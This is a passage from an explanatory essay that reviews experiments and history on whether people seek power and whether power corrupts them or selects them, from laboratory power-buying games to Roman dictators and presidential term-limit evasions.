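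Many of the buyers were being generous. The most common choice was to give B the full $16.30, and someone who pays 25 cents to give a stranger another $4 may care only about the stranger. Pikulina and Tergiman therefore added a second part. Suppose A had paid $1 and set B's earnings at $15. A then chose between that result ($11.30 for A and $15 for B) and the original $12.30 each. Someone who had paid because they wanted B to have $15 should choose the first, while someone who had paid for the pleasure of deciding should choose the second, since the dollar no longer buys any freedom to choose B's earnings.

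Participants abandoned 55 percent of the results they had paid for. Pikulina and Tergiman then classified the 178 people whose choices were consistent, meaning they paid up to some price and never above it. About 48 percent gave up no money in either part. Another 11 percent paid equally in both parts, so they seem to have cared about B's earnings and not about power. 27.5 percent paid in the first part and never in the second, which suggests that they valued power and did not care what B earned. A further 4.5 percent seemed to value both power and B's earnings.

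Those who valued only power were willing to pay $1.08 on average. They gave B an average of $9.91, which was $2.39 less than B would have had if they had done nothing. People who cared about B's earnings gave an average of $16.04. But the power buyers weren't consistently cruel. When everyone played the first part again at the end, 82 percent of them stayed in the same category. Only about a third of those gave B the same amounts as before, which suggests they liked choosing but didn't much care which amounts they chose.

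Gomez-Martinez and Herz object that A determines B's earnings in both parts, so the game only measures whether people prefer more power to less. Pikulina and Tergiman tried to show that choosing from a range is a form of power by asking 102 other people to rate imaginary managers. On a five-point scale, a manager who varied her workers' bonuses scored 4.06 for power and one who gave everybody the same bonus scored 3.06. But having more options didn't always make someone seem more powerful, since people saw no more power in a professor who graded students from 0 to 100 than in one who only passed or failed them.

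Changes to the game gave stronger evidence. When the money went to a charity instead of a person, only two of 50 consistent participants seemed to value power for itself. When A could pay only for a computer to set B's earnings at random, just one of 47 did. So buyers in the original game probably wanted to decide for themselves what happened to another person, rather than to enjoy picking a number or disrupting B's earnings. In another version, A could lower B's earnings but not raise them above $12.30. Ten of 48 people still seemed to value power for itself, although the average they would pay fell to 60 cents.

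### Paying to choose, and paying not to

Gomez-Martinez and Herz compared having power with having none. They first looked for two ways of paying a pair of strangers that a participant liked equally well. For example, someone might be just as happy with 2,000 points for each stranger as with 3,000 for one and 1,600 for the other. The participant could then choose between the two or leave the choice to another person. Since the participant liked both equally, the only reason to pay for the choice was to be the one who made it.

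Forty-one percent of participants would pay to keep the choice, 40 percent wouldn't pay either way, and 19 percent would pay to get rid of it. Those who paid to keep it gave up an average of 8 percent of their fixed payment for that part of the experiment, or about 14 pence. Those who paid to get rid of it gave up about 8 pence.

The 19 percent matter for judging stated refusals because they gave up money to avoid power they could have kept for free. In Pikulina and Tergiman's game, by contrast, 272 of the 288 participants accepted 25 cents to set B's earnings. This may well be because someone who took the 25 cents could still leave B with $12.30, whereas someone choosing between two strangers usually had to leave one of them worse off than they might have been. Much of what a ruler does disappoints somebody, and some people may be happy to have power only when they can avoid that.

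Gomez-Martinez and Herz also asked participants about their politics. People who would pay more to choose put less weight on equality between the two strangers and had a more favorable view of army rule and of strong leaders who don't bother with parliament and elections. But participants' scores on a questionnaire about power motives were hardly related to what they would pay, after the researchers allowed for personality and background, and would have identified the buyers little better than guessing. This may be partly because the questionnaire also covers status and prestige, which a private choice about strangers can't bring.

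### Gidseg's game

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let participants decide how much power to buy, so we can see whether they buy more than they use. The 193 participants were undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Again both players start with $12.30, and only one makes decisions. She can spend up to $2 to widen the range from which she can choose her partner's earnings, and the amount each dollar widens it changes from round to round. In some of the 11 rounds she can only raise her partner's earnings, in some she can only lower them, and in the rest she can do either.

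In a round where each dollar buys $2 of change in either direction, a participant who spends $1 keeps $11.30 and can set her partner's earnings anywhere from $10.30 to $14.30. If she raises them by $1.20, to $13.50, spending 60 cents would have been enough. The other 40 cents widened her range by 80 cents at each end, but she didn't use the extra range. Since she knew the rules before she paid and learned nothing new afterwards, Gidseg takes this as a sign that she valued the options themselves.

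In a control version, the same dollar lets her change only her partner's points. Her partner also starts with 12.30 points, and she can move them to anywhere between 10.30 and 14.30. The points are worth nothing and only appear on the screen beside the final earnings. Someone who buys power only to make her partner richer or poorer should spend nothing here.

The last task repeats Pikulina and Tergiman's test. The woman in the example would choose either $11.30 for herself and $13.50 for her partner, or $12.30 for each of them.

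Gidseg sorted participants by what they did with real money. Selfish participants bought power at most once in the 11 rounds. Among the rest, benevolent participants sometimes raised their partners' earnings but never lowered them, malevolent participants sometimes lowered them but never raised them, and capricious participants did both.

| Type | Participants | Average spent per round | Average change to partner's earnings per round |
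|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 55 (28%) | $0.56 | +$0.89 |
| Capricious | 72 (37%) | $0.93 | +$0.40 |
| Malevolent | 20 (10%) | $0.85 | −$1.11 |
| Selfish | 46 (24%) | $0.03 | +$0.08 |

About 84 percent of Gidseg's participants bought power over a stranger at least once. In the selfish group, only about 35 percent did, which left roughly 30 people, or 16 percent of the whole sample, who never bought any. The overall share is higher than the 64 percent in Pikulina and Tergiman's game, probably because Gidseg's participants could spend as little as 5 cents and a dollar sometimes bought $4 of change in each direction.

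The labels are a little harsh. "Selfish" only means that someone mostly kept their own money and left their partner alone. A person who raised their partner's earnings ten times and cut them by 5 cents once would count as capricious. Capricious participants left their partners somewhat better off on average, so the experiment doesn't show that more than a third of people are erratic tyrants. Still, 92 of the 147 participants who bought power repeatedly used it at least once to hurt a stranger who had done nothing to them.

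The people who spent the most were also not the ones most partners would have picked. If Gidseg had awarded a single position of power by lottery, with tickets sold in proportion to what each person spent, a capricious participant would have won about 58 percent of the time and a selfish one about 1 percent. Malevolent participants also spent more than benevolent ones, but only 20 participants were malevolent and the difference could be due to chance.

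Gidseg suggests that selfish participants might make the best power-holders if there were a way to select them. When they bought power, they always used it to help, and they raised their partners' earnings by an average of $2.65. In a separate set of fixed choices, they were also the least likely to pick a result that was worse for both players. But the $2.65 average comes from about 16 people who each bought power once, presumably when they had a particular kindness in mind, so it doesn't show what they would do with power they hadn't chosen to buy.

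### Options nobody used and points nobody needed

On average, participants left 24 percent of the power they bought unused. The figure was 34 percent in rounds that allowed changes in only one direction, but some people may have misread the rules and been unable to make the change they wanted. The 13 percent they left unused in rounds that allowed changes in either direction is more convincing. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before they started, and the screen showed them the highest and lowest earnings they could choose. They also didn't buy fewer unused options as they gained experience, which would be expected if they had been confused at first.

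A more mundane explanation is that some people paid before deciding how much to give. A person who isn't sure whether to give a stranger $1 or $2 might buy enough power to give $2, then settle on $1. She would be paying for time to think, as she might when buying a present.

The spending on points is harder to explain this way. Participants spent an average of 60 cents a round when they controlled money and 59 cents when they controlled worthless points. Benevolent participants bought about as much power in both versions, which means much of their spending can't have been for their partners' benefit. Malevolent participants who started with the money version bought much less power when they switched to points, which suggests they had been paying partly to do harm. Those who started with points showed no such difference. Gidseg thinks they may have taken the points more seriously because they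 hadn't yet seen the money version.

In the final task, most buyers turned down the results they had paid for. Benevolent participants preferred $12.30 each in about three-quarters of cases or more, and malevolent participants did so nearly every time. This suggests that even the generous buyers mostly enjoyed doing good themselves and cared less about whether it was done. But they may also have regretted the expense once they saw the two results side by side. Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment is evidence against regret as the main explanation, because most of their power buyers paid again when they got another chance.

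Gidseg also tested whether people enjoy others knowing about their power. Some participants knew that their decisions would count, while others knew there was only an even chance that they would. Some had partners who would see exactly what they had done, and others had partners who would learn only that somebody had influenced their earnings. None of this made a clear difference to how much power people bought or how they used it. If that holds outside the laboratory, keeping power secret won't make it much less attractive. But a ruler's fame is worth more than recognition from one anonymous student.

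### Could anyone have picked out the buyers?

Gidseg measured five broad personality traits, attitudes to risk and authoritarian views, and asked participants their sex, politics, religion and field of study. None of these reliably predicted which type a participant would be. Openness to new experience predicted spending most clearly. Participants spent about 8 cents more a round for each extra point of openness on an eight-point scale. More agreeable people also tended to spend more, but this link was weaker. The study tested many characteristics on just 193 participants, so it could easily have missed modest links. The six-country study, which had a much larger sample, did find some with political views.

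The choices people made without much power would have helped a little to identify the malevolent participants. In eight fixed choices, malevolent participants picked the more generous option 22 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for benevolent ones. But in four other choices, where one option was worse for both players, the two groups picked that option about equally often (11 percent for malevolent participants and 10 percent for benevolent ones). Looking only for obvious spite in these choices would therefore have missed the people who had paid to cut a stranger's earnings.

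None of these researchers asked participants beforehand whether they would buy power, so the experiments can't measure the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Researchers could easily describe the game to a separate group and ask them to predict what they would do. Such a test would be closer to the question about absolute power than predictions about electric shocks or cheating on sums.

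### Small stakes and silent partners

The share of people who seem to want power depends on how much they must be willing to pay to be counted. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's 41 percent includes people who would have given up less than a penny, while Pikulina and Tergiman's 27.5 percent includes only people willing to pay at least 25 cents. If the threshold had been a week's wages, the figure might have been close to zero. But the power was also tiny, and the same people might value a chance to run a country much more.

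On average, participants gave up far less than the prices shown on the screen, because Gidseg paid each of them for only one randomly chosen round out of 50. Spending $1 in a round therefore reduced expected earnings by 2 cents, and someone who spent the average 60 cents in each of the 11 money rounds gave up about 13 cents in expectation. The chance that the power would be real was just as small, so in principle the trade-off was the same. In practice, people may spend more freely when they probably won't have to pay.

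Boredom and curiosity could also explain many of the purchases, since power cost so little. A student who is in a laboratory for an hour and is repeatedly offered something to buy may buy it just for something to do. Pikulina and Tergiman therefore showed everyone beforehand what would happen on the screen if they paid, and had those who didn't pay type a few characters so that they were busy too. In an earlier version with 292 people, participants who declined to pay set their own earnings instead, and a substantial share still paid for power. The charity version is probably the best evidence against boredom and curiosity, because it offered just as much to do and almost nobody seemed to value the power for itself.

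Gidseg's results are more vulnerable to the objection that participants were just curious or bored. Curiosity should fade with practice, and spending didn't fall over the rounds. But bored participants would spend about as much on points as on money, and Gidseg's did. Gidseg didn't run a version in which the points belonged to nobody. That might settle the matter, since bored participants should keep spending even when there is nobody to have power over.

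The experimenters also offered participants power at a stated price. Many may never have thought of controlling a stranger's earnings before then, so buying this control was more like accepting an offer than pursuing power, even though it cost money.

Participants also didn't have to overrule anyone. Whether or not a participant bought power, the partner had no say in their own earnings and couldn't object, resist or take revenge. Real rulers take decisions away from people who want to make them. Having to do this might put off many of the people who paid 60 cents to adjust a stranger's earnings, but for others it might be part of the attraction.

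A participant in Gidseg's game who declined to buy power knew that her partner would get $12.30 and that nobody worse would take the power instead. Gidseg points out that benevolent people might compete harder for power if they were trying to keep it from someone malicious. Someone with only that motive for seeking power would therefore have looked selfish in this experiment.

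## Whether power changes people or selects them

The students who paid to set a stranger's earnings held their power for a few minutes, but rulers may hold theirs for decades, and many have used it terribly. One explanation is that power corrupts people who were decent before they had it. It may instead reveal what they were like all along, once nobody can stop them. Or the contest for power may favour people who were worse than average from the start.

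Each explanation gives a different reason to doubt someone who says they can be trusted with power. If power corrupts, even a sincere person with a blameless past could break their promise. If power reveals character, their past would be a good guide, as long as it included chances to mistreat people who couldn't retaliate. If contests for power select the wrong people, most of those who say they would refuse it may be right about themselves, but other people will get the chance to take it.

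Because of the selection effect, observing rulers can't show whether power changes people, so researchers assign power at random. The psychologist Jason Gwinn told Medical Xpress (2013) that this allowed him to study power itself, not "the sort of people who have the drive to take power". In his two experiments, with about 300 students, those given the more powerful roles attributed fewer uniquely human traits to the others.

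### Giving people power at random

In *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, MacLellan (2013) describes and tries to repeat David Kipnis's 1972 experiment on whether power corrupts. In the original, 28 business students supervised a worker from a distance. Half had powers such as raising or cutting the worker's pay, while the others could only use persuasion. The supervisors with powers relied on persuasion alone in 32 of 198 attempts to influence the worker. They also thought less of the worker, and 35 percent wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 percent of the other supervisors.

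With 14 people in each group, that is about five against 11, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. Supervisors without powers were also almost three times as likely to attribute the worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Kipnis's powerful supervisors may have been right, because someone who has just had a raise may well be working for the money. So the experiment suggests that power changes how people see those below them, but it is weaker evidence that power makes them behave badly. In MacLellan's pilot study, supervisors used their powers in only one of 16 attempts, far too few uses to overturn the original result.

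Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran a much better test, with real money. They randomly assigned 162 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders, and each leader made one decision. A leader with one follower could keep the default of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points while their followers lost 180 in total.

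In the researchers' statistical model, leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of enriching themselves at their follower's expense. Having either more followers or a fourth option raised the chance to about 60 percent, and having both raised it to 78 percent.

In a second study, the researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent said to leave things as they were, 16 percent chose the generous option, and only 3 percent chose the selfish one. The researchers told everyone these results, then made 168 of the students leaders for 15 rounds. All began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the fourth option.

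Most leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand later chose it. In the last ten rounds, 54 of the 67 whose power grew (81 percent) enriched themselves at their followers' expense at least once, as did 50 of the 94 whose power stayed the same (53 percent). Power made a bigger difference to how often they did it. Of the leaders whose power grew, 52 percent chose the selfish option at least half the time, compared with 20 percent of those whose power stayed the same.

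If the two groups were otherwise alike, about two-thirds of the powerful leaders who broke their standard would have broken it even with only one follower and a few dollars at stake. These students had said what a responsible leader should do, not what they would do themselves, so the figures don't directly measure the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. But they are a reason to be cautious when someone offers a good account of how power should be used as evidence that they would use it that way.

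### Whether the leaders had changed

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Let x be how much a leader takes, n the most that other people would accept, and l the leader's gain from each extra unit. Taking more than n makes the leader feel guilty, at a cost of g for each unit above it. Apart from a fixed starting sum, the leader's satisfaction is

lx − g × max(x − n, 0)

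and breaking the norm is worthwhile only if l is greater than g. The researchers assume that power reduces g, because powerful people are less sensitive to norms and to the harm they do.

If so, power does corrupt. But a leader could also behave worse without changing. The researchers kept the leader's gain at 5 points for every 6 the followers lost, so in their model a leader with a constant g would be no more tempted by 150 points than by 50. But guilt may not grow in proportion to the harm. Someone who would feel about equally bad taking either amount might turn down 50 points and take 150. Adding followers also spread the harm. If a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost only 20 each.

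The timing fits this simpler account fairly well. For leaders whose power grew, the predicted chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20 percent at first, 25 percent after they gained followers, and 39 percent once the larger prize was available. Leaders whose power stayed the same showed almost no change, so practice and boredom don't explain the rise.

Scores on an honesty questionnaire predicted how selfishly leaders behaved at the start, but power had about the same effect on honest and dishonest people. Its effect was over twice as large for leaders with high testosterone as for those with low testosterone, even after the researchers controlled for sex.

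Power may also do more harm when others don't respect the person who has it. Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students high- or low-status roles and let them choose tasks for a partner. Those with power but little status chose more demeaning tasks. Someone who seizes a country illegally would often have power without respect, too.

The most famous experiment with random roles is much less useful. In 1971, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo screened male students and randomly made half of them guards in a mock prison at Stanford University (*Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*). The guards became so abusive that the researchers stopped the experiment after six days. But much later, evidence showed that the experimenters had coached the guards to be tough. The guards may therefore have been obeying the people in charge, as the students in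 Amsterdam did, rather than responding to their own power over the prisoners.

### Whether power reveals character

According to a saying often attributed to Abraham Lincoln, the way to test someone's character is to give them power. On this view, power need not change anyone's character. It removes the need to please other people, so kind people act more kindly and selfish people more selfishly.

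*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) tested this by measuring moral identity, or how important being fair, caring and generous is to people's sense of themselves. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some of the 102 students then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the students took too many, the lottery would be cancelled for everyone.

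After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After recalling a time they had power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took 5.5. If the two groups were the same size, the average would still be 6.5, and a researcher who hadn't measured moral identity would conclude that power made no difference.

The result is encouraging because moral identity is measured by what people say about themselves. If the result held up, people's descriptions of their own values would help predict how they would use power. But Bendahan and colleagues also gave people a questionnaire about their character, and it did not separate those whom power made worse from those it didn't. Their leaders had real power over other people's money, while the students in the lottery experiment had only recalled a time when they had power.

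DeCelles and colleagues also surveyed 173 working adults. The more assertive people were more likely to admit cheating their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. This evidence is weaker because people who describe themselves as honest may also be less willing to admit cheating.

In a Dutch experiment by Van Dijk and De Cremer, which Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes, the title of leader made students greedier only if they already cared less about others. Students in groups of four could take tokens from a pool of 400, and the experimenters doubled what remained and shared it equally, so each token a student took deprived the group of two. Competitive and individualistic students took more when the experimenters called them the leader, and said they felt entitled to it. Cooperative students took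 no more as leaders than as followers.

Even if power brings out character, it may not do so reliably. Guinote, Weick and Cai argue in *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* that powerful people act on whatever comes to mind most easily. Often that is a habit or a long-standing preference, but it can also be something the situation has just suggested.

In one experiment, 30 students listed all the charities they could think of. Two weeks later, while expecting to play a manager or a subordinate, they chose three charities to receive some leftover research money. When they had to type their choices on a blank screen, the managers mostly picked charities from near the top of their own lists, and the subordinates did so much less. When the screen showed 13 well-known charities, the managers were no more likely than the subordinates to pick charities from near the top of their lists.

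In another experiment, the researchers told some of 86 students that their opinion would carry 60 percent of the weight in a university decision. These students acted more in line with their own character in an economic game than students with no say, unless a word puzzle had just made them think of the opposite idea. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) similarly found that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people had been thinking about it.

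If this is right, a ruler's conduct could depend heavily on who draws up the list of options. A decent ruler whose advisers talk only about threats might behave worse than an ordinary person would in the same position. But the charity experiment had only seven or eight people in each condition, and the other experiments relied partly on word puzzles, a method that has since come into serious doubt.

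### Remembering power

Much of what psychologists believe about power comes from priming people to feel powerful, which means using a brief cue, such as a memory or a set of words, to put them in that frame of mind. In one well-known experiment from 2003, described in Scientific American, 66 people wrote about either having power over someone or someone having power over them, and then sat with an annoying fan blowing in their faces. About two-thirds of those who had recalled having power pushed the fan aside, compared with fewer than a third of the others. The experiment had no neutral group, so the difference could have come entirely from the people who had recalled someone having power over them.

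The students in DeCelles and colleagues' lottery experiment also recalled having power. *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, published in 2010, likewise relied on priming. In one of its experiments, powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but also cheated more. One co-author was Diederik Stapel, who turned out to have committed fraud in other research. The 2010 paper's lead author, Joris Lammers, has said that the investigating committee cleared it, according to *Notes on the Psychology of Power*.

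Other researchers have had difficulty repeating results of this kind. In one study, people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly from their own point of view rather than from that of someone facing them. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reports that Many Labs 3, a large project, found no such effect of power on taking other people's perspectives. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists another failed replication, by a student project. Two failures are too few to show how often power experiments fail in general.

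A more basic problem is that recalling power may not make people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three experiments whose plans were published in advance. In the first, students who wrote about having power rated their sense of power at 4.50 out of 7, compared with 4.52 for students who wrote about an ordinary conversation. In the second, word puzzles didn't make people feel more powerful either. In the third, asking for more detail did make people feel powerful, but this had no clear effect on how much they cared about their reputations.

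*Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) also found that recall had a weaker effect than another way of making people feel powerful. It adds that the paid online workers who often take part in such studies dislike the recall task, which may be why some of them do it badly.

Priming studies in general have an even worse replication record. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* examined 70 attempts to repeat earlier results. Twelve of the 18 that involved an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a history of one famous priming effect, concludes that priming theorists have largely abandoned the research. Writing about one's own life for several minutes is more substantial than unscrambling a few sentences, so recall studies may deserve a little more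 trust than this record suggests.

Defenders of the method attribute its failures to people struggling to think of a time when they had power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, found that recall had a weaker effect, or even the opposite one, when people found it hard to think of an example. Someone who has to search hard for one may well conclude that they have very little power. This is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away any inconvenient result unless they measure the difficulty and state their predictions beforehand.

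This greatly weakens the lottery experiment, which had seemed the best evidence that good people behave better with power. It doesn't affect the experiments of Bendahan and colleagues, whose leaders really controlled other people's money.

### What happens when researchers combine the studies

The most recent meta-analysis seems to support the idea that power changes people. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 1,712 results from about 270,000 people. The theory holds that having power makes people notice rewards and act on their impulses, while lacking it makes them cautious and alert to threats. The data supported the theory well. But people who act on their impulses don't necessarily act badly. Power and boldness would also go together if bold people were more likely to gain power.

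Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, examined whether a temporary feeling of power makes people less helpful, generous or cooperative. They combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no clear effect overall. It made little difference whether researchers had assigned people to powerful roles, asked them to recall having power or primed them with words about power.

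The average combines results that differed by whether other people could see what participants did. When others could see, power made participants more generous by about 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could, power made them less generous by about 0.37, although that figure on its own could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, absolute power may make people less generous, because someone who no longer needs anyone's approval is much like someone nobody can see. But only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that made it clear whether anyone was watching. The table of individual studies also lists positive uncertainty ranges for several negative effects, so it may contain errors.

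Bendahan and colleagues found a large effect, while the meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues found almost none on average. One reason may be that many of the studies in the meta-analysis gave people a feeling of power but nothing to gain from using it. Leaders in Bendahan's Swiss experiment could make themselves considerably richer, and absolute power would offer far more.

### Who gets power

Experiments that assign power at random can't show who would have won it in a contest. According to Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), the psychologist Dacher Keltner finds that decent people who care about others are more likely to acquire power than megalomaniacs and sociopaths, because groups prefer to give power to those who will use it for the common good. Once these people have power, they tend to become more selfish.

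When Keltner's team studied an American college sorority, the women who gained influence over time were socially skilled and looked out for the whole group. The others gossiped about members who bossed people around. Scientific American adds that outgoing and emotionally stable people tend to rise in any group.

It is hard to know how far this applies to rulers. Members of a sorority live together and can easily share what they know about each other, while citizens know their politicians mainly from campaigns. Voters may not screen candidates sensibly either. In a 2010 experiment by Okimoto and Brescoll, people were less likely to vote for a fictitious female senator if her website described her as extremely ambitious, and this kind of description seems to hurt women more than men. In a dictatorship, there may be no voters to persuade, and willingness to use violence could be a serious advantage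 because, as Svolik observes, nobody can enforce agreements among the people at the top.

Even a small bias in promotion adds up over a career. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 20 is ruthless and that ruthless people are one and a half times as likely as others to win each promotion. After six promotions, they would hold about 37 percent of the positions. If colleagues instead recognized their ruthlessness, and they were only nine-tenths as likely as others to win each promotion, their share would fall to under 3 percent. Keltner could therefore be right about junior positions but wrong about the most senior ones, if later contests reward different qualities.

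Studies of people who already have power are hard to interpret. Nautilus mentions German research in which 76 prisoners convicted of high-level white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers who had not gone to prison. This suggests that narcissists in business are more likely to break the law, or at least to get caught, but it doesn't show that they are more likely to become managers. The researchers also tested the prisoners after their careers had ended, so some may have become more narcissistic while they were in charge.

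A better way to study selection is to measure what people are like first and then see who takes power when they have the chance. Gidseg's experiment came close. The participants who spent the most on power were often the ones who used it erratically or cruelly, but he classified them only after seeing how they used it.

Selection and change can also reinforce each other. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes research by Nicole Mead and colleagues in which giving people power made them feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others, but mainly if they already wanted power. Maner and Mead found a similar pattern when they put students in charge of a group and warned them that they could lose the position to someone who performed better. Students with a strong desire for dominance tended to exclude talented members, even though this hurt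 the group, while those who mainly wanted prestige did not.

If these results hold for larger stakes, experiments on ordinary students will underestimate how much power changes rulers, because the people power affects most are also the most likely to seek it.

### What each comparison can isolate

A made-up example makes it easier to see why researchers can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose these are the shares of people who would seriously mistreat others if they had the chance:

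| | Without power | With power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 10% | 20% |
| People who win power | 15% | 45% |

Someone who compares rulers with ordinary citizens will find a 35-point difference in mistreatment but can't tell where it comes from. A psychologist who gives power to ordinary people at random will find that it adds only 10 points, while a biographer who follows the same rulers from before they took office will find that it added 30. Replacing the rulers with ordinary people would cut mistreatment by 25 points. A personality test might still suggest that selection hardly matters, since only 5 points of the difference existed before anyone had power.

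Both Kipnis and Bendahan's team assigned power at random, which isolates the average effect of giving power to the kind of person who takes part in such studies. Researchers who want to test whether power brings out existing differences must also measure people's character beforehand, as Van Dijk and De Cremer did. Neither design can show who wins power outside the laboratory.

To test whether power changes people or selects them, researchers can compare leaders who won their position with leaders who got it by lot. If both have the same power, any difference must come from how they got it. Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh, Katja Rost and colleagues have run such experiments. They see drawing lots, including from a shortlist of qualified candidates, as a way to reduce hubris, partly because they think people who know they were lucky have less reason to believe they deserve to be in charge.

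If winning a contest makes people feel entitled, winners may behave worse than leaders picked by lot even when the contest hasn't favoured worse people. Researchers could separate entitlement from selection by holding a contest, keeping the results secret and then choosing leaders by lot from everyone who took part. Any difference in behaviour between leaders who had won and leaders who had lost would reflect what they were already like, because none of them would know the results.

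When someone behaves well without power and badly with it, power may have corrupted them by giving them new desires, or revealed them by letting them act on old ones. It is hard to tell which. One test is how they behave where their power doesn't reach. If power only gave them an opportunity, they should behave there as they did before. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) found that power increased people's self-interest even outside the setting in which they held it. It also found suggestive evidence that having power over others weakened their moral reasoning. This gives some support to Kant's fear that power damages judgment, though nobody has shown how long the effect lasts.

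Drawing lots could also help show who would accept power, because a lottery for a real position would reach people who had never thought of applying. If the organisers recorded everyone who declined, they would know how often ordinary people refuse, at least for positions with limited power.

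## Rulers who could have kept power

Some rulers have had a real choice between keeping power and giving it up, and their decisions are the best available evidence on whether people who hold power would keep it.

### Roman dictators

For much of the Roman Republic, a dictator was a lawful emergency official. Two elected consuls normally shared power for a year. If a problem was too urgent or awkward for them, one consul named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked every other official until he had dealt with the problem, and custom then required him to resign at once. Wilson's *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship* counts at least 85 dictatorships over three centuries, or about one every three and a half years.

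Nearly all of these men seem to have resigned on time. Wilson, in *Dictator*, treats departures from the rules as rare. An exact count isn't possible, partly because it is unclear what "on time" meant. Many accounts give a limit of six months, but recorded practice doesn't always fit it. Even if four of the 85 had overstayed, that would be under 5 percent.

That is an impressive record, but many of these dictators had little to give up, so resigning was not much of a test of character. Romans appointed some to run elections when the consuls were unavailable, 12 times during the First Punic War and eight times during the Second. They appointed others to hold games, or to hammer a nail into a temple wall as protection against plague.

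Dictators who commanded armies had more to lose, but their power was far from absolute. The consuls stayed in office under them, the Senate controlled the treasury, and the tribunes, who represented ordinary citizens, could sometimes obstruct them. Some may have faced prosecution afterwards. The Senate tended to recommend men it trusted, so the office probably attracted fewer schemers than an open contest would have.

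The stories of early Roman dictators giving up power may be idealized. In the most famous one, Cincinnatus leaves his farm, rescues a trapped army and resigns as dictator on the sixteenth day. By the time Romans started writing history, no one alive remembered a military dictatorship, so stories about the earliest dictators may mostly reflect what later Romans admired.

The office then fell out of use for 120 years, until Lucius Cornelius Sulla, who had just won a civil war, revived it in a different form in 82 BC. An assembly passed a law that made him dictator, approved his earlier crimes, including the killing of his political enemies, and let him rewrite the constitution. Yet he stepped down after about three years and retired to the countryside, according to Big Think.

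Nobody forced Sulla out, so he is probably the best historical example of someone giving up nearly absolute power. He used that power badly, though, and his massacres may even have made it easier to leave, because many of the people who would have wanted revenge were dead.

Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted 11 days. He held elections and resigned, so anyone judging him by that alone would have classed him with the dutiful dictators before him. He later held the office for about a year, then took it for ten years, and in early 44 BC accepted it for life. A group of senators killed him less than two months later. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *The Roman Dictatorship* (ACOUP, 2022) that by then the Republic had been essentially dead for several years. If so, the earlier dictators may have resigned partly because they still had a working state to hand power back to.

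### Washington in 1783

George Washington is the usual modern example of a man who could have ruled and chose not to. On 23 December 1783, after the Americans won their war against Britain, he went before Congress in Annapolis and resigned as commander of the army. King George III supposedly said that if Washington did this, he would be the greatest man in the world.

Washington probably had less chance of ruling than the legend implies. Most of his soldiers had gone home months earlier, and only a few hundred were still under arms. Congress couldn't levy taxes or pay the troops it had. The 13 states had their own governments and militias, so he couldn't have gained control of the country by capturing one capital. He would have had to subdue the states one by one, which Britain had just failed to do with a much larger army.

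Washington's conduct in March 1783 is better evidence. Officers at Newburgh, New York, were furious about their unpaid wages, and an anonymous letter urged them to defy Congress. Washington still had an army and could have exploited their grievance, but he talked them out of defying Congress. He also left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, when no law required him to go and he would very likely have won again.

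### Presidents at the end of their terms

Famous cases can't provide a base rate, because people remember them for being unusual. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, tried to look at every president who reached a term limit from 2000 to August 2018. They found 234 cases, in 106 countries, where a president's last permitted term ran out.

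They counted a president as trying to evade the term limit if he stayed past it or took a formal step towards staying, such as starting to amend the constitution or bringing a court case. For plans that never got that far, they asked whether the president had done anything concrete and whether the plan had led to serious unrest. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia counts because he bullied opponents into supporting an amendment and gave up only the day before the bill was due in parliament, when he realised it might fail. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina doesn't count because she never backed the idea of a third term, although talk of one brought huge protests.

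Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts, about 26 percent of 234, although they describe the share as a third. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached their limit tried to get around it. Six of the 60 attempts would have helped a past or future president, and excluding them lowers the overall share to 23 percent.

| Main method | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
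|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so roughly one term in six ended with a successful evasion. Leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts.

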